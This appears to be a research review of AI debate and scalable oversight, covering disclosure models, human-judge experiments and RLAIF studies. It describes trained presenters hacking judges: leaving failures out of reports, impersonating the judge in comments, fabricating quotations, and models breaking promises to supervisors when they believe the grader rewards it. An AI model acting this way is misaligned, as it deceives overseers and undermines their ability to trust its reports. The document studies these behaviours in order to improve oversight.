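When exposure expires, Cao and Sun prove there is only one equilibrium estimate. One advocate shows everything above that estimate and the other everything below it. In large pools, equal exposure then leads to an estimate equal to the true mean for any distribution the two sides share, however lopsided, because deviations above the mean balance those below it. When exposure is fully movable, each side shows only its most extreme observations. If observations can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, equal exposure then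 leads to an estimate of 5 whether the true mean is 3 or 8. Letting advocates move even a small part of their exposure makes each withhold some mildly favourable observations, because showing those would take exposure from stronger ones.

Expiring exposure also has a drawback, since the receiver still sees only part of the evidence. If observations are evenly spread and the two pools are large and equal in size, selection raises the variance of the estimate by 25% compared with full disclosure.

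Cao and Sun don't discuss AI debate, but by inference, a debate with a fixed number of turns resembles their second case. A debater who leaves out a weak item can use the turn for a stronger one. Two rare, strong items can therefore take up as much of the debate as two of the thirty weak ones, and the judge never sees the other 28. If each of the 32 items had a slot that only it could fill, the naive judge would see them all and reach 12%.

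The resemblance is only partial. The judge in feature debate adds up evidence instead of averaging it, so enough extra turns correct the error. With fully movable exposure, more data doesn't help, because each side can keep concentrating on its extremes. Still, the comparison suggests a change to debate when a developer can list the evidence in advance, such as a fixed set of tests or log files. The rules could give each item its own slot and leave the slot visibly empty if neither side fills it. This wouldn't work for arguments that nobody has thought of yet.

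### Unequal evidence, shared goals and unequal skill

Training a model to debate a copy of itself gives both sides the same abilities but not necessarily the same information. An agent that wrote a program may know about failures that its opponent cannot look up. In the earlier example, the program had six passes and four failures. If each side may show any number of results and the opponent has found two of the failures, the naive judge puts the probability that the program is sound at 42%. If the opponent has found only one, the judge puts it at 74% and approves a faulty program.

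The advocates in Cao and Sun's model don't need to see each other's evidence, because each can learn enough from its own when the pools are large. But giving them equal exposure can produce a wrong estimate if one side's evidence varies more than the other's. In one example, the true value is either 4 or 6. The advocate for a high estimate has the more variable evidence if the truth is 4, and the advocate for a low estimate does if it is 6. Equal exposure then gives estimates of 4.3 and 5.7. Giving the advocate for a high estimate 31% of the exposure would correct the first error, and 69% would correct the second, but whoever divides the exposure doesn't yet know which value is true.

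The debaters must also have the goal of getting different verdicts. If the opponent in the persuasion example gained from approvals too, it would not challenge the presenter's test, and the overseer would again approve 60% of systems. Debate's zero-sum reward removes this incentive to collude, but Kovařík and Carey warn that the incentive could return if, for example, both debaters were penalized for an inconclusive debate. A zero-sum reward also doesn't guarantee that the trained models have opposed goals, so two copies of a model with the goal of getting a program approved might still cooperate. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but note that it could be harder to judge than the first.

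Differences in skill can matter as much as differences in information. In the simple contest over the pass rate, suppose the program passes 60% of tests but running a test takes the opponent twice as much effort as it takes the presenter. The odds double from 1.5 to 3, and the judge's estimate rises from 60% to 75%. If a test takes the opponent four times as much effort, the estimate is 86%. Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win even from worse positions. They also expect losing debaters to complicate the debate in the hope of a lucky result, as losing players do in Go.

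Evenly matched opponents can still mislead a judge who has all the evidence, by choosing how to interpret it. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyses a court that can't perfectly tell which side's model is more likely to have produced the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger reward if it does. In equilibrium, the court's decisions are biased towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at comparing the two models. A debate that rewarded every win equally would presumably weaken the incentive to exaggerate, since an extreme answer would lower a debater's chance of winning without increasing the reward.

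## How human judges handle selected evidence

Most of the economic models assume a judge who fully accounts for how the evidence was selected, while feature debate assumes one who doesn't account for it at all. In experiments, people fall between the two on average, but individuals differ widely.

### Missing information and unseen numbers

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied senders who chose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers who had no repeated feedback weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. In the theory of unraveling, by contrast, receivers assume the worst about silence, so senders gain nothing by staying silent.

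How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Training can also teach a model to exploit raters' trust by leaving information out, as the section on disclosure explained.

A receiver who is too trusting when a sender withholds information may have forgotten that the sender could be hiding something, or may have misjudged how often senders do so. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the second possibility by telling participants exactly how a computer program selected what they saw. The experiment therefore tests whether people account for selection when they already know how the evidence was selected.

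The program drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more for more accurate estimates of the six numbers' average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then revealed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any number still missing was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before starting.

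In one task, participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two others were missing. The best estimate counted each missing number as 70, which gives (520 + 2 × 70)/6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The participants' average answer was 119.4. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, and its average answer was 109.8.

Enke treats each answer b as a mixture of the two calculations, plus random error:

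$$b=(1-\chi)\,b_{\text{aware}}+\chi\,b_{\text{naive}}+\text{error}$$

χ is 0 for a selection-aware judge and 1 for a selection-naive judge. The average answer in the task above implies a χ of 0.47, and the average χ over all eight tasks was 0.49.

Few participants consistently made a partial allowance for selection. About half (53%) answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either allowed fully for selection or ignored the missing numbers completely. The less consistent participants also leaned towards neglect, with an average χ of 0.35.

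Recruiting more raters wouldn't average the error away, because the people who ignore the missing numbers all err in the same direction. People may not correct each other either. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants who saw two other people's estimates mostly kept their own.

### What feedback and reminders change

Enke gave another group six extra tasks before the main eight. After each round, these participants saw the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. They then neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to receivers without repeated feedback, so experience may help more in some settings than in others. But scalable oversight will often lack such feedback, because giving it requires knowing the right answers.

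A reminder worked better. When participants were told in the instructions and on the screen to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown, average χ fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

The reminder's success suggests that many people hadn't thought about the missing numbers. In another version, the program hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. If the visible numbers averaged 120, the best estimate was 110, since each hidden number was worth 100 on average. Neglect was just as common in this version. Lack of ability doesn't explain much of it, because almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100 or all below it.

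Harder arithmetic made people more likely to forget the numbers they weren't shown. In one task, some participants saw 130 four times, while others saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Every missing number had to be a 70 in both groups, so correcting for selection was equally easy. But across such tasks, average χ was 0.13 in the group with the simple numbers and 0.25 to 0.29 higher in the other group. An overseer reading a long test log or a technical argument has much more to process than four numbers, and may have less attention left for what the AI omitted.

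Filling in a reasonable value for each missing item may help judges more than a reminder does. In the control group, whose screen displayed such a value for each missing number, 80% of participants could be classified as allowing for selection exactly. This requires someone to know what values to fill in, and usually nobody knows that for an AI's unreported findings. The previous section's suggestion of a visibly empty slot for each unreported test would require only a list of the tests, and would at least act as a reminder.

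### A consultant who keeps back the key passage

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested judges in a setting closer to AI oversight. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they couldn't read. Human experts, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story. They argued in front of the judges and could reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine.

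In debate, two experts each defended one of two answers. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single expert defended one answer and the judge could ask questions. The expert's answer was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

The consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, and their sessions lasted longer. Michael and colleagues looked for the cause of each wrong verdict and found that in 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. That is only about 13 of 25 cases, so the exact share is uncertain.

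These judges knew that a consultant might be hiding something. They said consultancies felt harder than debates because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or withholding relevant passages. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right passage, but it is hard to ask for a passage without knowing that it exists. The aware judge in the software example had the same problem.

An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage only if they notice that it matters. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. An error could have more than one cause. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, which would be easy to do.

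When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time when it was the dishonest consultant, compared with 60% when a human was. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the human experts are probably a better guide to current AI presenters than GPT-4 is.

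The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the pool of debaters changed over time. The judges also had unusual advantages. They could trust every quotation, they learned the right answer after each session, and they had no prior opinion about the fictional events.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who did have opinions on the topic, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for three rounds as a debater or a consultant, with access to reference sources. Each format had 448 sessions.

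Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, which left debate about 10 points ahead. Debate's lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, so those figures don't show that it works better on people with mainstream views. The groups differed after consultancy, when mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% and sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. But this difference could be due to chance, since a test of whether the effect of the format depended on prior belief gave p = 0.13.

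A lone consultant was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that the share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. About half of the judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one after hearing a consultant argue for it.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

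Consultancy is a deliberately harsh comparison because its adviser is wrong half the time, and ordinary AI advice is wrong much less often. If judges are right 84% of the time with a correct adviser and 37% of the time with an incorrect one, a single adviser matches debate's 70% accuracy once it is right about 70% of the time. If the adviser is right more often than that, it produces more accurate verdicts on average than debate. But if a developer used these verdicts as rewards in training, the AI would be rewarded for 63% of its wrong answers, which would give reinforcement learning many chances to strengthen the arguments that won approval.

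Rahman and colleagues classified the AIs' persuasion strategies but didn't vary the evidence the judges saw. Their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of selected evidence, wording and the judges' prior beliefs, and can't show how much each assumption about the judge contributed.

### Debate without private evidence

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no source text that the judges lacked. The debater argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The study had 507 human participants across five formats.

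Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The result is encouraging, but the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only modestly better than guessing between the two statements. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

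| Study | Debaters | What they had that the judge lacked | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The full story | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Greater general knowledge | 58% | 49% |

Debate led by 9 or 10 points in all three studies, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the questions and judges were so different. Overall accuracy varied much more. One plausible reason is that only the first group of judges could rely on quotations certified as genuine. Judges who can't verify what the debaters present may be unable to verify an opponent's objection either.

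Carro and colleagues also recalculated the results as group votes, weighted by each person's confidence, and found that accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest for further checks, but this would mean rechecking most cases.

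Since neither side held private evidence, this study says little about allowance for selection. It mainly shows that hearing both sides can correct a mistaken belief, and that hearing one side usually doesn't. (The next section covers the AI judges in the title.)

### The same evidence, argued differently

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of argument while keeping the evidence almost the same. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story with a known solution. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments with one of four techniques: giving prominence to early information (anchoring), using logical fallacies, adding jargon, or writing at greater length. They applied each technique to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others.

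Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. This shift is measured from a neutral position, so moving a technique from one side to the other changed a side's support by about 17 points.

The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment can't show whether some techniques work better than others.

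The experiment tests accurate reading. Both debaters drew on the same story, and the opening statements of the facts stayed the same across versions of a debate. The longer arguments are a partial exception because they added a supporting reason. An opponent could respond in every debate, but this didn't cancel the effect of style. However, the researchers left the opponent's text unchanged, so it contained no objection to the jargon or fallacy they had added.

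Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if at least one of six AI judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore reflect rewrites selected because they were likely to work, and an AI that happened to write in jargon might have less effect. For training, though, the screened figure may be more relevant, because reinforcement learning also selects for whatever sways the judge. Reinforcement learning could search far more widely than this study did, but the study doesn't show that models would learn these techniques without instructions.

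Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but they used only four stories and fixed the order within each. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two pairs may simply have differed in difficulty. Overall accuracy was probably only about 52%. The cases were hard because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty.

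Few people noticed the techniques. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly identified the side that had used one, and 11% identified the type. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a technique may protect people from it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased.

Participants who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. They chose this approach themselves, so telling judges to focus on physical evidence might not produce the same gain, though that would be easy to test. Even if the advice worked, a presenter could still mislead judges by choosing which physical evidence to mention.

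### Experiments that nobody in this group has run

None of these studies measures how well people allow for selection by an AI. Enke's study isolates the ability to allow for selection, but it used numbers and a simple selection rule that participants knew. In the experiments with consultants, the presenter chose both the evidence and the wording, so either could have caused a wrong verdict.

A variation on the study by Michael and colleagues could test whether judges make mistakes because they don't know how the evidence was selected or because they fail to allow for the selection. One group of judges would see passages drawn at random from the story. A second would see the same number of passages, presented just as plainly but chosen by an AI to support a particular answer. The difference in accuracy would show how much damage selection does. A third group would see the chosen passages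 and learn how the AI had picked them. If these judges did better than the second group, knowing how a presenter selects evidence would be useful. If they made the same mistakes, they might be failing to allow for the selection, or the chosen passages might contain too little information.

Knowledge of the presenter is the least tested of the three assumptions. A fourth group could receive an outdated description of the AI's selection rule. That would reproduce the driver-installation example, where the evaluator's suspicion was right before training and wrong afterwards. People who have just learned to correct for the old rule might do worse than people who were told no rule, because they would confidently correct in the wrong direction.

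The presenters in these experiments were also weaker adversaries than training could produce. They were people trying to win, or models following instructions, and neither had learned from thousands of verdicts by the judges they faced. Collecting that many verdicts from humans would be slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers often use AI judges instead.

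## AI judges, and presenters trained to win their approval

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model given written instructions judges outputs in place of human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) say RLAIF could become a dominant way to train models on tasks without known answers. They consider it natural for developers to let the previous generation of a model judge the next, which would make the judge weaker than the presenter.

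### How training finds the omission that works

A judge can be reliable with ordinary presenters and still fail with one trained to win its approval. Suppose half of all programs are sound, and each report on a faulty program leaves out one of 20 kinds of detail, such as which tests timed out. The judge approves every sound program and notices every omission except missing timeouts. An untrained presenter chooses what to omit at random, so the judge approves 5% of faulty programs. About 95% of the programs it approves are sound, and a developer who measured this would reasonably trust the judge.

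Now suppose the presenter is rewarded for approval, and each round of training doubles the odds that it chooses the one omission the judge misses. The odds start at 1 to 19 and reach 1,024 to 19 after ten rounds, so the presenter leaves out the timeouts 98% of the time. The judge still notices the other 19 omissions, but it now approves 98% of faulty programs, and only about half of the programs it approves are sound. This is an example of judge hacking, in which a presenter gains approval by exploiting the judge's errors without improving its work.

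A one-off experiment with an untrained presenter would have found that the judge rejects faulty programs 95% of the time, but not that a presenter can learn to get them approved. An untrained presenter that writes ten drafts about a faulty program has a 40% chance of producing at least one that would win approval, and with 50 drafts the chance is 92%. A trained presenter needs only one draft, because it has learned an omission that also wins approval for new programs.

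Random errors are less dangerous here too. If the judge overlooked every kind of omission 5% of the time, the presenter would gain nothing by favoring one kind over another, and the share of faulty programs approved would stay at 5%.

### Whether a critic improves the judge's labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared ways of labelling answers, without training any model on the labels. A stronger model solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the answer-only condition, the judge saw only the problem and the answer. In consultancy, the stronger model also argued for its answer. Debate added a critic, which stated whether it agreed with the answer and argued for that view.

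Nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in the human experiments.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

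| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
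| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The first gain depends on the prompt's wording, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. This reduction is the more useful improvement for training, because a presenter can learn to exploit a judge's endorsements of wrong answers.

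Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge who saw only the answer, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the last two pairings. Those judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as a report to be weighed. A judge who relies on the critic's word has to know how reliable the critic is, which is the knowledge of the presenter that the proposals assume, while a judge who checks the claim only has to read it accurately. The mirror-life study in the previous section also found that debate did not help weaker AI models, possibly for a similar reason.

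Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could explain much of the difference.

The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap. Elasky and colleagues warn that further rounds might still help in training, which their experiment didn't test.

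### Training with an opponent

Kenton and colleagues did train on the judge's verdicts. They trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in two roles: Alice, who solves competition-style maths problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. It voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

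Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for true answers. The peak was only slightly higher with Bob, but accuracy stayed near it. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

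An opponent can have this effect without catching every trick. Suppose a presenter can either work hard on a program, which produces a correct one 60% of the time, or submit a faulty program and leave the timeouts out of its report. The judge always approves correct programs. Without an opponent, it also approves faulty programs whose reports omit timeouts, so omission earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for honest work. If an opponent exposes the omission more than 40% of the time, honest work earns a higher average reward, and training will favour it.

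This works only if the opponent usually fails against sound programs. If it persuades the judge to reject half of them, honest work earns only 0.3, and the opponent would have to expose omissions more than 70% of the time for honest work to earn more than omission. If the opponent always wins, the presenter has no reason to prefer honest work to omission.

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias towards long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, although the accuracy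 of the solutions still rose.

Bob remained dishonest despite word limits. His default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for defeating them. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex. When the judge was deliberately weakened by having to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first, he routinely fabricated quotations from Alice's solutions.

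Giving Alice a reply partly made up for the weaker judge, bringing accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, a reply made no difference, which is consistent with the results of Elasky and colleagues.

Rewards also overrode instructions in the other direction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore them and eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test. A goal acquired in training might be much harder to remove than an instruction.

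It is less clear whether the critic has to learn along with the presenter. In preliminary runs, an unchanging critic did no better than no critic, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the critic must train too. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who found that adding a critic raised accuracy but that optimising it added little. Gould and colleagues picked the best of several outputs instead of training a model, though, and a presenter may need a longer search than that to find a fixed critic's blind spots.

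A critic that can recognise a mistake may still be unable to persuade the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues' critic, Bob, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they trained it with the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

### The judge's ability and the presenter's lead

Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge is easier to hack. This could be due to the judge's own ability or to the presenter's lead over it. If the lead matters more, judges have to improve as fast as the models they judge. If the judge's own ability matters more, a good enough judge might remain usable for several generations of presenters.

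Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems, and paired them with eight fixed judges in 12 combinations. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, and answered yes or no when asked if the final answer was correct.

The table shows some of the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps. The last column gives the relative fall in the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. For example, if a judge went from rejecting 80% of wrong answers to rejecting 40%, the column would show 50%.

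| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after | Fall in wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% | 82% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59%, 94% | 33%, 21% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60%, 88% | 33%, 30% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% | 37% |

Acceptance rose in every combination where Wang recorded it, while accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding the larger model for true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so in that case the judges held it back. The smaller model made no clear gain even when rewarded for true answers, so little can be inferred about the judges from its failure to improve. But its accuracy collapsed with the weakest judge, which didn't happen when it was rewarded for true answers.

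The clearest evidence about the judge's lead over the model comes from two combinations that Wang chose in advance. In one, the judge was 6.3 times the size of the model it judged (3 billion parameters against 0.5 billion). In the other, it was 4.9 times the size (7 billion against 1.5 billion). The first judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner than the second, though it should have lasted at least as long if relative ability determined how quickly judges were fooled.

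Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling correct from incorrect solutions before training were less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap in ability was only −0.30, which could be due to chance. However, Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

In 11 of the combinations, the judge was also at least as large as the model in training. The one smaller judge solved about as many problems as the model it judged. Scalable oversight concerns judges that are less capable than the models they oversee, so the results support using better judges but don't show that the presenter's greater ability is harmless. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters also show that size alone isn't a good guide to a judge's quality.

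### Presenters that take the judge into account

A presenter may also adapt to a judge without being trained on that judge's verdicts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and opinion questions. They then described to each model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and asked which side it would rather argue. The models frequently switched to the side that suited the judge, in both debate and consultancy, but rarely switched when no judge was described.

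Only the debaters saw the description of the judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective, and the models persuaded it more often when they argued for their original positions. Switching sides may therefore have made them win less often. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether switching sides to suit a judge leads to worse verdicts. But in debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, both sides can give the same answer, and if both choose the one that suits the judge's prejudices, nobody argues against it.

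Training can strengthen this tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

To change that belief, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers put these preferences in the training data because stating them in the prompt might have seemed like a test. Each copy then faced a programming task that it couldn't finish without a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

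| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding tests, the versions also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The influence of user and developer preferences that didn't involve the grader stayed fairly steady. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern on a second honesty test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model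 that OpenAI released.

A reward-seeking presenter is hard for a judge to correct for because it may not follow a single rule when selecting evidence. It might report every failure to a grader it believes looks for omissions, and hide failures from one it believes counts completed tasks. An overseer who inferred the presenter's rule from audited reports could then be wrong about all the unaudited ones. To allow for the selection, the judge would also need to know what the presenter believes about the judge.

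### When only the presenter has the source

In the experiments by Elasky, Kenton and Wang, the judge could see the whole problem. Alice kept her reasoning private, but a capable enough judge could have worked out the answer without it. The tricks that succeeded mostly made the judge misread what it was shown. In one of Wang's examples, the strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly listed 5, 8 and 28 pictures and then added them up to 31 instead of 41. These experiments therefore test whether the judge reads accurately more than whether it allows for evidence being selectively chosen.

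Greater ability helps a judge less when evidence is missing, as it was for the aware judge in the example of ten software tests. Wang's finding that better judges are harder to fool may therefore not apply to such cases.

Earlier work suggests that the distinction matters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate beat consultancy when judges couldn't read the story in question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found smaller gains in maths, coding and logic. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from the opponent bringing out missing passages.

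*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an experiment in which debaters were trained to win over a judge that saw a story only through the quotations they selected. The judge was also trained, so that its confidence would match how often it was right. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research, explains that an AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than necessary. With the better judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger presenters made the judge significantly more accurate.

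This is the most direct evidence that debate can work when trained presenters choose what the judge sees. It doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because training could improve the debaters' arguments as well as their choice of quotations. Both debaters also had access to the story. Bob didn't need that kind of access in the maths experiment, because the problem and Alice's solution were enough to find a mistake. But a critic who sees only a report on a program can't reveal that some tests timed out. A presenter who left out the timeouts would keep earning a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for honest work, unless the judge counted the missing results against the presenter.

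## Oversight rules that ask less of the judge

An overseer who doesn't trust a judge to account for selectively chosen evidence can build the correction into the procedure. Under a rule such as "reject any program whose report leaves out a result", the judge doesn't have to work out why a result is missing. But this moves part of the burden from the judge to whoever designs the procedure, who has to know enough to write a good rule.

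### Verdict rules fixed in advance

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein look for the best rules for a listener who has time for only two pieces of evidence. In their example, translated to AI oversight, a program has five parts, each of which either works or doesn't. The overseer wants to approve the program if at least three parts work, and all 32 combinations are equally likely. The presenter knows which parts work and wants approval. It can prove that a part works but can't fake a proof.

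If the overseer approves whenever the presenter shows two working parts, every program with exactly two gets through, so the overseer wrongly approves ten of the 32 combinations. The overseer does better by splitting the parts into two groups, parts 1 to 3 and parts 4 and 5, and requiring two working parts from the same group. A program with three working parts always has two in one group, so no good program fails. Of the ten combinations with exactly two working parts, only four have both in the same group, so the mistakes fall to four. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this is the minimum when only one side speaks.

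An opponent can reduce the number to three. The presenter shows one working part, the opponent replies with one broken part, and the judge looks up the verdict:

| Part the presenter shows to be working | Broken parts that win the debate for the opponent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

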